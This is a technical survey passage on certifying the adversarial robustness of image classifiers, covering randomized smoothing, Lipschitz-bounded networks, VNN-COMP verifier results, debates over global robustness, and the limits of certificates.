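Certifying inputs at the moment of use avoids the problem of unrepresentative test sets. The system runs the verifier on each input x it receives, returns κ(x) if the verifier certifies x, and abstains otherwise.

Mangal and colleagues prove that when such a system answers, no attack within ε has changed the answer. Suppose an attacker produced x by altering an original input x₀ by at most ε. Then x₀ is in the ε-ball around x, and the certificate at x covers that whole ball, so κ(x₀) = κ(x). The system needs neither x₀ nor a way to detect the attack, and the proof requires no assumptions about the input distribution. The answer can still be wrong if κ(x₀) was wrong.

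The guarantee does not stop an attacker from making the system abstain. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the three-feature classifier is robust under l_∞ with ε = 0.1, so the system answers. An attacker can lower every feature by 0.1, to (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The sum is then 1.2 and the class is still 1, but lowering each feature by another 0.1 would reduce the sum to 0.9 and change the class. The verifier therefore can't certify the altered input, so the system abstains. A complete verifier will certify every altered version of an input only if the classifier is robust at the original for 2ε, because the ball around an altered input can extend that far from the original.

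Abstaining also requires a fallback, such as a human operator or a simpler program. Lorenz and colleagues argue that with limited time or money, the fallback will either give worse answers or fail to keep up. An email filter can hold a message for later, but a car looking for obstacles has to act immediately. Attackers can therefore cause harm by triggering abstentions. Lorenz and colleagues' backdoor can send most inputs to a fallback that the designers expected to handle only a few.

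The check has to be fast. One way to achieve this is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. Suppose a two-class network outputs a number f(x) whose sign decides the class. The class cannot change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. In the three-feature classifier, f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1 and K is √3 under l_2, so the distance at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.5/√3, which is the exact robustness radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that developers can calculate K in advance, so the certificate takes only one ordinary run of the network.

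For a deep network, the usual bound on K is the product of the constants of its layers, which can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves x1 and doubles x2. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 4 instead of 1 makes the certified distance a quarter of what it could be. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this loss by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve l_2 distances exactly.

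### Randomized smoothing

The certificates so far are deterministic, so if the verifier works correctly, they are never wrong. Randomized smoothing gives a certificate that has a small chance of being wrong. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, whose answer at x is the class the original classifier gives most often when someone adds random noise to x. In the standard version, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier is robust at x under l_2 up to a distance of

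σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.99, the distance is about 2.33σ.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates a lower bound by classifying many noisy copies of x. If all of 1,000 copies get the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified distance is about 2.46σ. If all of 10,000 copies do, the distance is about 3.20σ, so using ten times as many copies extends it by less than a third.

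Hu and colleagues report that the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, which is why most researchers test it on 1,000 images or fewer. They also consider a false certificate rate of up to 0.1 percent unacceptable for security. This is too strict for a test-set figure, since sampling 1,000 images already adds almost four percentage points of uncertainty. Their objection is stronger when the system is in use. If the system draws new noise every time, an attacker could keep submitting the same altered input until a false certificate appears.

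The 99.9 percent confidence here allows for unlucky noise samples at one input, whereas the 95 percent confidence in the Hoeffding example allows for an unlucky choice of test inputs.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Under l_2, Hu and colleagues report the highest verified robust accuracies in their comparison of deterministic methods. The best earlier network is BRONet (2025) in every row except the last, where it is LiResNet (2023).

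| Dataset and ε | Best earlier network | LipNeXt | LipNeXt, accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 29.0% | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 14.2% | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from the network's size. LipNeXt's ImageNet network has two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet. On CIFAR-10, with networks of similar size and no artificially generated training images, LipNeXt leads by only 71.2 to 70.6 percent. The two ImageNet rows describe different networks because Hu and colleagues trained one for each ε, so no single network has both 41.2 percent at the small distance and 22.4 percent at the large one.

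An l_2 distance of 36/255 is small. It allows one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.65 of a step each. On CIFAR-10, the same LipNeXt network has a verified robust accuracy of 68.6 percent at 72/255 and 55.8 percent at 108/255. A system that checks inputs at the moment of use with ε = 36/255 would answer correctly on 81.7 percent of unaltered test images. However, the certificate ensures that it still answers after any attack within 36/255 for only 68.6 percent of them, which is the figure for 72/255.

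For l_∞, the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art reach 66.04 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 35.49 percent at 8/255, and 28.35 percent on TinyImageNet at 1/255. These may not be the highest figures, since Melis and colleagues report new records for ReLU networks on several benchmarks, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to methods that limit the Lipschitz constant.

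The l_∞ and l_2 figures are not comparable because neither ball contains the other. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255, which the l_∞ ball allows, moves the image an l_2 distance of about 111/255, well outside the l_2 ball of radius 36/255. The l_2 ball allows a single value to change by 36/255, which exceeds the l_∞ limit of 2/255.

### How VNN-COMP chooses its inputs

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between verifiers. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The researchers who propose a group choose its networks and inputs, and many deliberately avoid a representative sample.

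For CIFAR-100, the proposers drew random test images and removed those that a basic verifier could certify. About 18 percent of the remaining problems have known adversarial examples, which the proposers kept to catch verifiers that wrongly declare an input safe. For vision transformers, a more complex type of network, they removed both the easy images and those for which an attack succeeded. For the six networks with 10,000 test images each, Kaulen timed a verifier on every image and then picked ten per network, including three on which the verifier had timed out. These timeouts make up 30 percent of the selected problems, compared with 5 percent of the original images.

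Other groups of problems do not use test images. The problems for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks cover whole regions of possible flight situations, and the organisers know the answers to some artificial problems in advance.

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The number solved indicates how capable the verifier is on hard problems. Neither that number nor the share of problems in which it proved the property, about 59 percent, estimates how often any network is robust in use.

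Izza and Marques-Silva criticise earlier competitions for assessing robustness on randomly sampled inputs, and argue that any result declaring a network robust must be wrong. That is true if "robust" means robust at every input, but a competition result covers only the inputs in the problem. The organisers use these results to compare verifiers.

Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no such errors. A bug in a verifier can make a certificate false, and it can affect many test images at once, which Hoeffding's inequality does not account for. In the long term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output their proofs so that a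 separate program can check them.

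## Can a classifier be free of adversarial examples everywhere?

A proof of global robustness would rule out adversarial examples around every input a classifier could receive. That is stronger than a certificate, which covers one input, or a test-set figure, which describes future inputs only on average. Izza and Marques-Silva argued in 2023, and again in a 2025 revision, that no classifier with real-valued features can be globally robust unless it puts every input in the same class. They also concluded that robustness cannot be certified. Their theorem is correct under a condition they leave unstated, but it doesn't rule out certificates for individual inputs.

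### The proof

A classifier is not globally robust for any ε > 0 if it assigns different classes to two inputs a and b and the straight line between them lies in the input space. The class is κ(a) at a and different at b, so the initial stretch of class κ(a) ends at some point z on the line. Every ball around z contains inputs of class κ(a) and inputs of another class. So for any ε > 0, some input within ε of z has a different class from z, and the classifier is not robust at z.

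The three-feature classifier assigns class 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 1. On the line from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0), the last point in class 1 is z = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The sum there is exactly 1, so lowering any feature by any amount changes the class.

The unstated condition is that the input space has no gaps. Suppose the only feature is a number that lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the class depends on which interval contains it. No path leads from one class to the other, and the classifier is robust everywhere for any ε below 1. Under the l_∞ norm, the same is true of a classifier that uses only a yes-or-no feature, coded as 0 or 1, and ignores the real-valued ones.

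Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had already pointed out that no useful classifier can be robust at every point. They took this as a reason to redefine global robustness, while Izza and Marques-Silva see it as a problem for the whole field.

### One feature and five training inputs

To illustrate the theorem, Izza and Marques-Silva trained a linear classifier on five inputs with a single feature. The inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 are in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 are in class 1. The learned rule assigns class 1 when

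0.93198992 × x1 − 0.64735516 ≥ 0

This puts the boundary at about 0.69459, and the rule classifies all five inputs correctly. The nearest training input is 0.7, about 0.0054 away. Someone who checked only the training inputs would find the classifier robust for any ε below 0.0054, even though it is not robust at the boundary for any ε.

The theorem implies only that there must be a boundary somewhere, so it does not explain why this one is so close to 0.7. A boundary at 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, would also classify the five inputs correctly. The classifier would then be robust at each of them for any ε below 0.15, which is about 28 times the current boundary's distance from 0.7.

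It also doesn't establish how many inputs are near the boundary. If inputs to the three-feature classifier are uniformly distributed, 28.4 percent of them are not robust under l_∞ at ε = 0.1, but only about 3 percent at ε = 0.01. With many features, the share can be much larger. Suppose a classifier adds up 784 pixel values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and compares the total with 392. The total has a standard deviation of about 8, and moving every pixel by 0.01 can change the total by almost 8, so about two thirds of inputs are not robust at ε = 0.01.

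### Discrete features

When features take discrete values, a small enough ball around an input contains only that input. Under l_0 this happens whenever ε is below 1, because no feature can change. If real-valued features are rounded to multiples of a step δ, it happens under l_∞ whenever ε is below δ. For images with 256 brightness levels, every classifier is globally robust for ε below 1/255, but only because each image is compared with itself alone.

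Once ε is at least the smallest step, a classifier that predicts more than one class again cannot be free of adversarial examples everywhere. Any two inputs a and b with different classes are connected by a path that changes one feature at a time, one step at a time. The class must change on at least one of these steps, and the inputs before and after that step are adversarial examples for each other.

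This argument assumes that every combination of values is a possible input. Suppose three yes-or-no features record whether a car is red, blue or green, and exactly one is "yes" for each car. Any two different valid inputs then differ in two features, so every classifier is robust on all valid inputs under l_0 with ε = 1. Izza and Marques-Silva note that research on explanations already accounts for such constraints, and suggest re-examining robustness in the same way.

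### Searching for a close pair

To find violations of global robustness, Izza and Marques-Silva join two copies of a network. One copy receives x and the other receives y, and a solver searches for values of x and y that are within ε of each other but get different classes. In the 2025 version, they used the verifier Marabou on five networks, with l_∞ distances and a limit of one hour per query. For three of the networks, Marabou found such a pair at all three distances tried (0.1, 0.05 and 0.001), taking between 0.07 and 51 seconds. For the other two, both convolutional image networks, it ran out of time at ε = 0.1.

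The theorem guarantees that a pair exists even when Marabou times out, and a much easier way to find one is to search the line between two images that the network puts in different classes. The image halfway between them differs in class from at least one of the two, so the search continues on that half of the line. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, ten halvings give a pair within 0.001 of each other under l_∞. This takes 12 runs of any network, including the two on which Marabou timed out. The resulting images are usually blends of the two originals, such as a faint 3 on top of a faint 8, and a camera or scanner might never produce them.

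The 2023 version used 13 binarized networks, whose weights take only two or three values, because solvers handle them better. Eight classify handwritten digits and five classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The solver found a pair for every network under both l_0 and l_∞, usually within a few seconds, although one search took 158 seconds. The l_0 pairs differ in a single pixel value. The digit networks round brightness to steps of 0.61, so the smallest meaningful ε under l_∞ lets every pixel change by more than half of the brightness range. Two images that far apart can look completely different, and a good classifier might be right to put them in different classes.

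### Can robustness still be certified?

Izza and Marques-Silva base their claim about certification on a definition from a 2019 paper on randomized smoothing by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Under this definition, a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily prove that the prediction is constant in some region around that input. The prediction is not constant in any ball around the boundary point z, so if "any input" means every point, no useful classifier on a connected space meets the definition.

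A certificate covers robustness at only one input v. The theorem shows that robustness fails for at least one input, but it can still hold for others. In the one-feature example, the classifier is robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.005, because every input from 0.695 to 0.705 is in class 1. Izza and Marques-Silva calculate this radius, and their formal definition of local robustness also refers to a particular point. They then write that they have proved that no model is locally robust, but their proof shows only that no model is locally robust at every point.

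They propose using robustness tools to compute distance-restricted explanations, which also depend on proofs about single inputs. If the theorem made such proofs worthless, the explanations would be worthless too. They also use the theorem to show that a distance-restricted explanation at a boundary point includes at least one feature, however small ε is. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), it includes all three.

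The 2025 version makes the same argument in milder language:

| Subject | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| The usual experiments for assessing robustness | "invariably misguided" | "invariably inconclusive" |
| Efforts to certify robustness | "necessarily futile" | "can be ineffective" |
| Ongoing efforts to deliver local robustness, in the conclusion | "misguided" | sentence removed |

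The revised conclusion also says that the problems with certification arise when inputs are unconstrained. But other strong claims remain, including that experiments showing a network to be robust must be wrong. The new version also acknowledges that most robustness research implicitly considers only inputs from some distribution, and one of the main replies to the theorem relies on this point.

### Robustness only where the data lie

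Mangal and colleagues describe the goal of defences as robustness at every input the data distribution can produce. A classifier can meet this goal if its decision boundary runs through a gap between the classes, where no real inputs occur.

If a classifier is robust at two inputs in different classes, those inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would lie in both ε-balls and would have to belong to both classes. In the one-feature example, 0.4 and 0.7 are 0.3 apart, so no classifier that gets both right can be robust at both when ε is 0.15 or more.

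When the classes are far enough apart, accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Leino that for any distribution with well-separated classes, there is a function that is accurate, robust and also easy to certify. Its exact robustness radius is the difference between its two highest scores divided by its Lipschitz constant. But training may not find such a function, and approximating it with a ReLU network takes more capacity than representing a boundary that is robust but not easy to certify.

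Requiring robustness only on the data distribution gives no guarantee for inputs outside it, and someone has to specify where the data lie. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that there is no formal description of the "relevant" balls, so researchers often use those around a test set. Whether the results apply to future inputs then depends on how well the test set represents them.

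An alternative is to describe a region explicitly and prove that the classifier gives one class throughout it. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) does this for a system that detects anomalies in time series, which it first converts to histograms. The paper defines the region with constraints based on features of the training histograms, such as the minimum and maximum at each point, weighted sums and local means. A program can check whether a new input satisfies these constraints, whereas it cannot easily tell whether an input belongs to a distribution. However, the paper has results for only one type of anomaly. The proof does not cover inputs outside the region, and an input inside the region but near its edge may still have an adversarial example just outside.

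### Classifiers that abstain near the boundary

Leino and colleagues consider every input but let the classifier abstain, which they write as ⊥. They call a classifier globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes, not counting ⊥. The classifier must therefore abstain on a strip at least ε wide between any two classes.

They build such a classifier by adding one output to an ordinary network. Let y_j be the highest score, and let K_i limit how much score i can change per unit of distance. The new output is

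y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j) × ε over all other classes i

This adds to each competing class's score the most that score could rise, and the most the predicted class's score could fall, within ε. The network abstains when y_⊥ is higher than y_j. For example, suppose two classes have scores of 3 and 1 and both constants are 1. At ε = 0.5, y_⊥ is 2 and the network makes a prediction, but at ε = 1.5, y_⊥ is 4 and it abstains.

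Whenever the network assigns a class instead of abstaining, the original network is robust at that input for ε. Calculating y_⊥ with ε/2 is enough to guarantee global robustness for ε. By the halfway-point argument above, two inputs that get different classes must then be more than ε apart.

Abstaining leaves some inputs without an answer. In the one-feature example, global robustness for ε = 0.1 means abstaining within 0.05 of the boundary, from about 0.645 to 0.745, which includes the training input 0.7. To reduce such abstentions, Leino and colleagues count ⊥ as always wrong during training, which tends to keep the strips away from the training data. In 2021, one of their networks was correct and certified on 63 percent of handwritten digits at an l_2 distance of 1.58, which was a record. It abstained or gave a wrong answer on the other 37 percent.

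The theorem still applies to a network that can abstain, because ⊥ is also an output and has its own boundary. The network still classifies some inputs and abstains on others arbitrarily close to them. The new definition allows this, which is reasonable when abstaining is safe. A network that always abstains would also satisfy the definition, so it has to be used together with a measure of usefulness such as verified robust accuracy.

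The guarantee also depends on the constants K_i being high enough. Leino and colleagues estimate them with power iteration, which repeatedly applies a layer to a vector to find the direction that the layer stretches most. If the iteration stops early, the estimate can be too low, and the network may then answer when it should abstain. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier certifiers of this kind. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language that supports proofs about code, and proved it correct.

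### Definitions that exempt uncertain predictions

Some definitions limit changes in a network's scores, but not changes in its class. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, verifies (ε, δ)-global robustness, which requires inputs within ε of each other to have outputs within δ of each other. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small change in the output can still change the class. The three-feature classifier shows this if its output is x1 + x2 + x3 − 1. Moving every feature by up to 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3 anywhere, but at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) the class can still change. The definition is more useful for networks that predict a quantity, such as a steering angle.

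Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, keep the class but use confidence to decide which inputs count. A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted class. On the boundary, the top two classes have equal probabilities, so confidence is at most 0.5. A threshold τ above 0.5 therefore excludes every boundary point. They compare two versions of this idea:

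- The asymmetric version requires that if confidence at x is above τ, every input within ε of x has the same class.
- The symmetric version requires this only of neighbours whose confidence is also above τ.

Suppose a network takes a single number x, classifies it by whether it is negative, and has confidence 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)). Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than about 1.0986 from 0. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the symmetric version holds, because confident inputs in different classes are at least 2.197 apart. The asymmetric version fails, because 1.1 is confidently in one class and −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is in the other. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric version is enough when a person reviews uncertain predictions.

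Their tool, TwoSafe, follows two inputs through the network together and tracks how far apart their outputs can be. The previous tool could handle only networks of up to 15 ReLU units. The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours. They tried no threshold below 0.6.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier for CERN | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
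| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Human activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

These guarantees don't depend on a test set, but they cover only small distances. The activity network's inputs run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is 0.05% of the range. The ACAS Xu result covers only part of the input space, where three of the five features vary by less than 0.1.

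A bigger weakness is that these definitions depend on how confident the network is. In the example above, dividing the network's scores by ten would not change any predicted class, but confidence would exceed 0.75 only when x is more than about 11 from 0. The asymmetric version would then hold for ε = 10, even though the boundary has not moved, because the guarantee would apply to fewer inputs.

A global robustness guarantee that covers only inputs above a confidence threshold may apply to no inputs at all. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest threshold at which global robustness holds when each numerical feature can change by up to ε steps. On the Adult dataset, at ε = 4 and ε = 5, no valid input could reach the threshold it found. Anyone using such a guarantee needs to know what share of real inputs is above the threshold.

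### Probabilistic global guarantees

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) consider random inputs from a stated distribution instead of every input. They specify the distribution with a probabilistic program, which uses random choices to generate new handwritten characters in each of 50 classes. For each character, they estimate the share of the ball around it that the classifier assigns to a different class, and count the character as robust if that share is at most a tolerance t.

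The share of robust characters fell from 95.0 percent at a tolerance of 10^−5 to 86.4 percent at 10^−10 and 73.5 percent at 10^−15. If these estimates are accurate, at most 73.5 percent of characters have no adversarial examples at all. Ordinary random sampling with 100,000 samples per character found no violations at the two smaller tolerances, so it could not have revealed this difference. Li and colleagues instead used a method that moves step by step towards the boundary. Because this method is slow, they applied it to only 60 of 800 characters and predicted the rest by regression. The regression adds an error that a statistical bound on the choice of characters does not cover.

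Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, go further and average over the ball. Their "tower robustness" is the probability that a classifier is correct at a random point in the ball around a random input. They argue that requiring no adversarial examples at all is too strict and makes robustness scores too low to be informative. Suppose the five training inputs in the one-feature example are equally likely and ε is 0.1. The classifier is robust at four of them, or 80 percent. Around the fifth, 0.7, it is correct on 52.7 percent of the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, so its tower robustness is 90.5 percent.

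Statistical tests of individual balls also give bounds on tower robustness, but these can be wide. For example, if 90 percent of inputs pass a test at the 5 percent significance level that allows 1 percent of the ball to be wrong, the bounds are 80.1 and 99.9 percent.

Neither method protects against an attacker who searches for the worst point. If 1 percent of every ball is misclassified, tower robustness is 99 percent, but an attacker who can find the misclassified points reduces accuracy to zero. The 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues showed that tailored changes can do much more damage than random noise. Probabilistic guarantees are better suited to sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody chooses.

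### What if the distribution is wrong?

Izza and Marques-Silva object that an inferred input distribution may be wrong. This objection applies to Li and colleagues, to Mu and Lim, and to anyone else who claims robustness only where the data lie. A probabilistic program states the assumed distribution explicitly, so others can inspect it, but the distribution may still be wrong. The objection does not apply to the definitions of Leino and colleagues or Athavale and colleagues, which cover every input in a stated space. Those definitions, however, leave some inputs without an answer or a guarantee.

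Izza and Marques-Silva also see an inconsistency in using a distribution to choose which inputs to certify. The verifier still treats every point in the ball as possible, including points the distribution would rule out, and they know of no clear way to exclude those points. Including them can prevent the verifier from issuing a certificate, but any certificate it does issue is still valid, because a proof that covers the whole ball also covers the likely inputs in it. When the threat is an attacker, it also makes sense to treat original and altered inputs differently, because the original comes from the world, while the attacker chooses the altered input and has no reason to choose a likely one.

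## What can be wrong with a prediction that has no adversarial examples nearby?

A proof of robustness shows only that the classifier's output stays the same, or nearly the same, under small changes to the input, up to some size ε. The prediction can still be wrong or depend on a feature that the classifier should ignore, and changes larger than ε may alter it. If ε is too large, the l_p ball around the input contains inputs that belong in another class, so a robust classifier must misclassify some inputs in the ball.

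### Wrong predictions with valid certificates

A certificate does not depend on the input's true class. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an input can have a certificate even after an attacker has altered it. For example, the three-feature classifier puts (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) in class 1. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.2 gets (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which sums to 0.75 and falls in class 0. Bringing the sum back to 1 requires changing at least one feature by more than 0.083, so a verifier using l_∞ will certify class 0 for the altered input at ε = 0.08, even if the correct class is 1.

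This is consistent with the proof by Mangal and colleagues that no attack within ε can have changed a certified answer, because the attacker in the example moved each feature by 0.2, much more than the certified 0.08. The certificate is therefore useful against attackers who cannot exceed ε, but someone has to show separately that an attacker is limited to changes of that size.

Cullen and colleagues also describe a noisy classifier that gives the same class 75 percent of the time at every input. Randomized smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ certifies it everywhere, up to an l_2 distance of about 0.67σ, although its answers don't depend on the input. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend that only trusted people have access to the certificates.

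Robustness is some evidence that a prediction is right. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. But this training usually lowers overall accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained for l_∞ robustness at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same design. None of the robust networks was more accurate on unaltered images, and where the designs matched directly, they were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews evidence that adversarial training also widens the differences in accuracy between classes.

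### A loan model that uses only a protected attribute

Suppose a loan model receives an applicant's income and savings, both scaled between 0 and 1, and a protected attribute such as sex, coded 0 or 1. It approves the loan exactly when the attribute is 1.

Under l_∞ with ε = 0.1, every input in the ball around an applicant has the same attribute value, because the other value is a distance of 1 away. The model therefore has no adversarial examples near any applicant. It is even globally robust, which is possible because its decision depends only on a discrete feature. If the lender's past decisions followed the same rule and the lender treats them as the true classes, the model's verified robust accuracy is 100 percent.

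Computing a single abductive explanation is enough to reveal the problem, because the only one for every applicant is {protected attribute}. Fixing that attribute guarantees the decision whatever the income and savings are, but the decision can still change if only income and savings are fixed.

The explanation has to be a plain one, because the distance-restricted explanation is empty at ε = 0.1, where the model is robust, and doesn't include the attribute until ε reaches 1. A robustness check under l_0 with ε = 1 would also find the problem, since changing only the attribute reverses every decision. But someone who has only the l_∞ certificate has no reason to suspect that another norm would give a different result.

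Wu and colleagues use a medical example to criticise explanation tools that don't prove their explanations correct. In the example, a tool reports that a diagnosis depends only on a patient's skin lesions, although patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. If the lesions are exactly the same and only skin tone differs, the lesions alone can't be a plain abductive explanation, but they can be a distance-restricted one if skin tone is coded 0, 1 or 2 and ε is below 1.

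In images, the wrong feature is often an object or a background. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs and labels a photograph of a cat with a tennis ball as "dog". Changing every pixel by a few brightness levels does not remove the ball, so the classifier can be robust at this photograph. It can also be robust at photographs of dogs with tennis balls, where a test set would count its answer as correct.

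Mangal and colleagues call a model "conceptually sound" if it relies on features that people recognise as appropriate. They argue that robustness is necessary for this, because a change that means nothing to people should not affect the prediction. The tennis ball example shows that robustness is not sufficient.

### Does robust training increase reliance on backgrounds?

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that robust training can increase a network's reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the class in the training data but do not determine it. Some researchers had blamed adversarial examples on such features, which suggested that robust training would reduce this reliance.

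Their explanation starts from linear models. Suppose one model gives a weight of 1 to a core feature, which does determine the answer. Another gives weights of 0.5 each to the core feature and a spurious feature that usually has the same value. An attacker limited to ε can shift their outputs by these amounts:

| Norm | Core feature only | Core and spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | ε | 0.5ε |
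| l_2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| l_∞ | ε | ε |

Under l_1 and l_2, the attacker has to divide a limited budget between the core and spurious features, so using the spurious one makes the model more robust. Under l_∞, the attacker can change both by the full ε, so using the spurious feature helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the core one, because the model can then give it a smaller weight.

To test this on images, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, covering two designs, two norms and five values of ε, with ordinary networks. One test pastes objects onto new backgrounds, first from images of the same class and then from random ones. Nine of the ten l_2 networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the backgrounds became random, but only five of the ten l_∞ networks did. For one l_2 network with ε = 5, accuracy fell by 18.9 percent,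 compared with 9.7 percent for the ordinary network of the same design. In a second test, 95 percent of the training images showed land birds on land or waterbirds on water. Swapping the backgrounds hurt performance more in all ten l_2 networks and six of the ten l_∞ networks than in ordinary ones. The gaps tended to grow with ε. The evidence is much stronger for l_2, because the l_∞ counts of five and six out of ten are close to what chance would produce.

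They also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the tint usually matched the class. The more often it did, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. A high robustness score can therefore come partly from a spurious feature that the test set shares with the training data.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found more mixed results in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, where they trained linear classifiers on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. When the features were moderately correlated, training on data with l_∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature. When they were strongly correlated, the effect depended on which feature separated the classes more clearly. If the core feature did, l_∞ perturbations could still help, but if the spurious feature did, both l_2 and l_∞ perturbations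 could increase reliance on it. Wang and colleagues did not test this on photographs, where it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) examines inverse adversarial training, which alters training images to make the network more confident instead of less. This shifted the network's attention towards backgrounds more than standard adversarial training did. Suppressing all background information was a poor remedy, because backgrounds sometimes help to identify an object. The effect of robust training on the features a network uses thus depends on the norm, the data and the training method, and a certificate does not show what that effect was.

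### Changes outside the ball

Many changes that do not alter an image's true class are far larger than any ε in common use. Moving a sharp edge in a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, which is an l_∞ distance of 1. Putting a 5 × 5 pixel white sticker on a black part of a CIFAR-10 image is an l_2 change of about 8.7, or 61 times the usual certified distance of 36/255. Attackers can use such changes. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that cause a vehicle to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

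Robust training does not reliably help with larger changes. Moayeri and colleagues tested their networks on photographs of household objects in people's homes, with unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The robust networks were already less accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy on these photographs fell by more than that difference would explain. Under noise and blur, which affect object and background alike, their accuracy fell only in proportion to that difference. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that keep the class.

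A network can also make confident predictions on inputs far from any image a developer would certify. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90 percent confidence. They estimated that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

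Across 18 networks, this number fell as robustness increased, but even the most robust networks confidently classified an enormous variety of images that people would not recognise. Part of the link with robustness comes from the method, because a slight change to the noise is enough to fool a less robust network, which leaves the images almost as varied as the noise. Still, the results show that certificates around test images do little to constrain a network elsewhere.

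One remedy is to define the ball over the parameters of a change, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of over pixels. Rotations of up to 10 degrees form an interval of angles, although the rotated images do not form an l_p ball in pixel space. Mangal and colleagues point to methods that certify the prediction for every angle in such an interval. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. It uses a model that can alter the weather, contrast or background colour of an image, and trains the classifier to be correct under the worst setting. The protection covers only changes that someone thought of and could describe with a few parameters.

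### When the ball is too large

The usual reason for wanting robustness is that changes within ε don't affect the true class. If one does, a robust classifier is wrong somewhere in the ball. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied inputs that belong in a different class from the original but get the same prediction, and called them "invariance-based adversarial examples". These inputs are not adversarial examples under the definition used here, because the prediction does not change.

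A simple case is a digit classifier that first sets every pixel brighter than 0.5 to white and every other pixel to black. This step makes the classifier very robust under l_∞, since it removes most small changes. But it also removes faint strokes, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1 before the network receives it.

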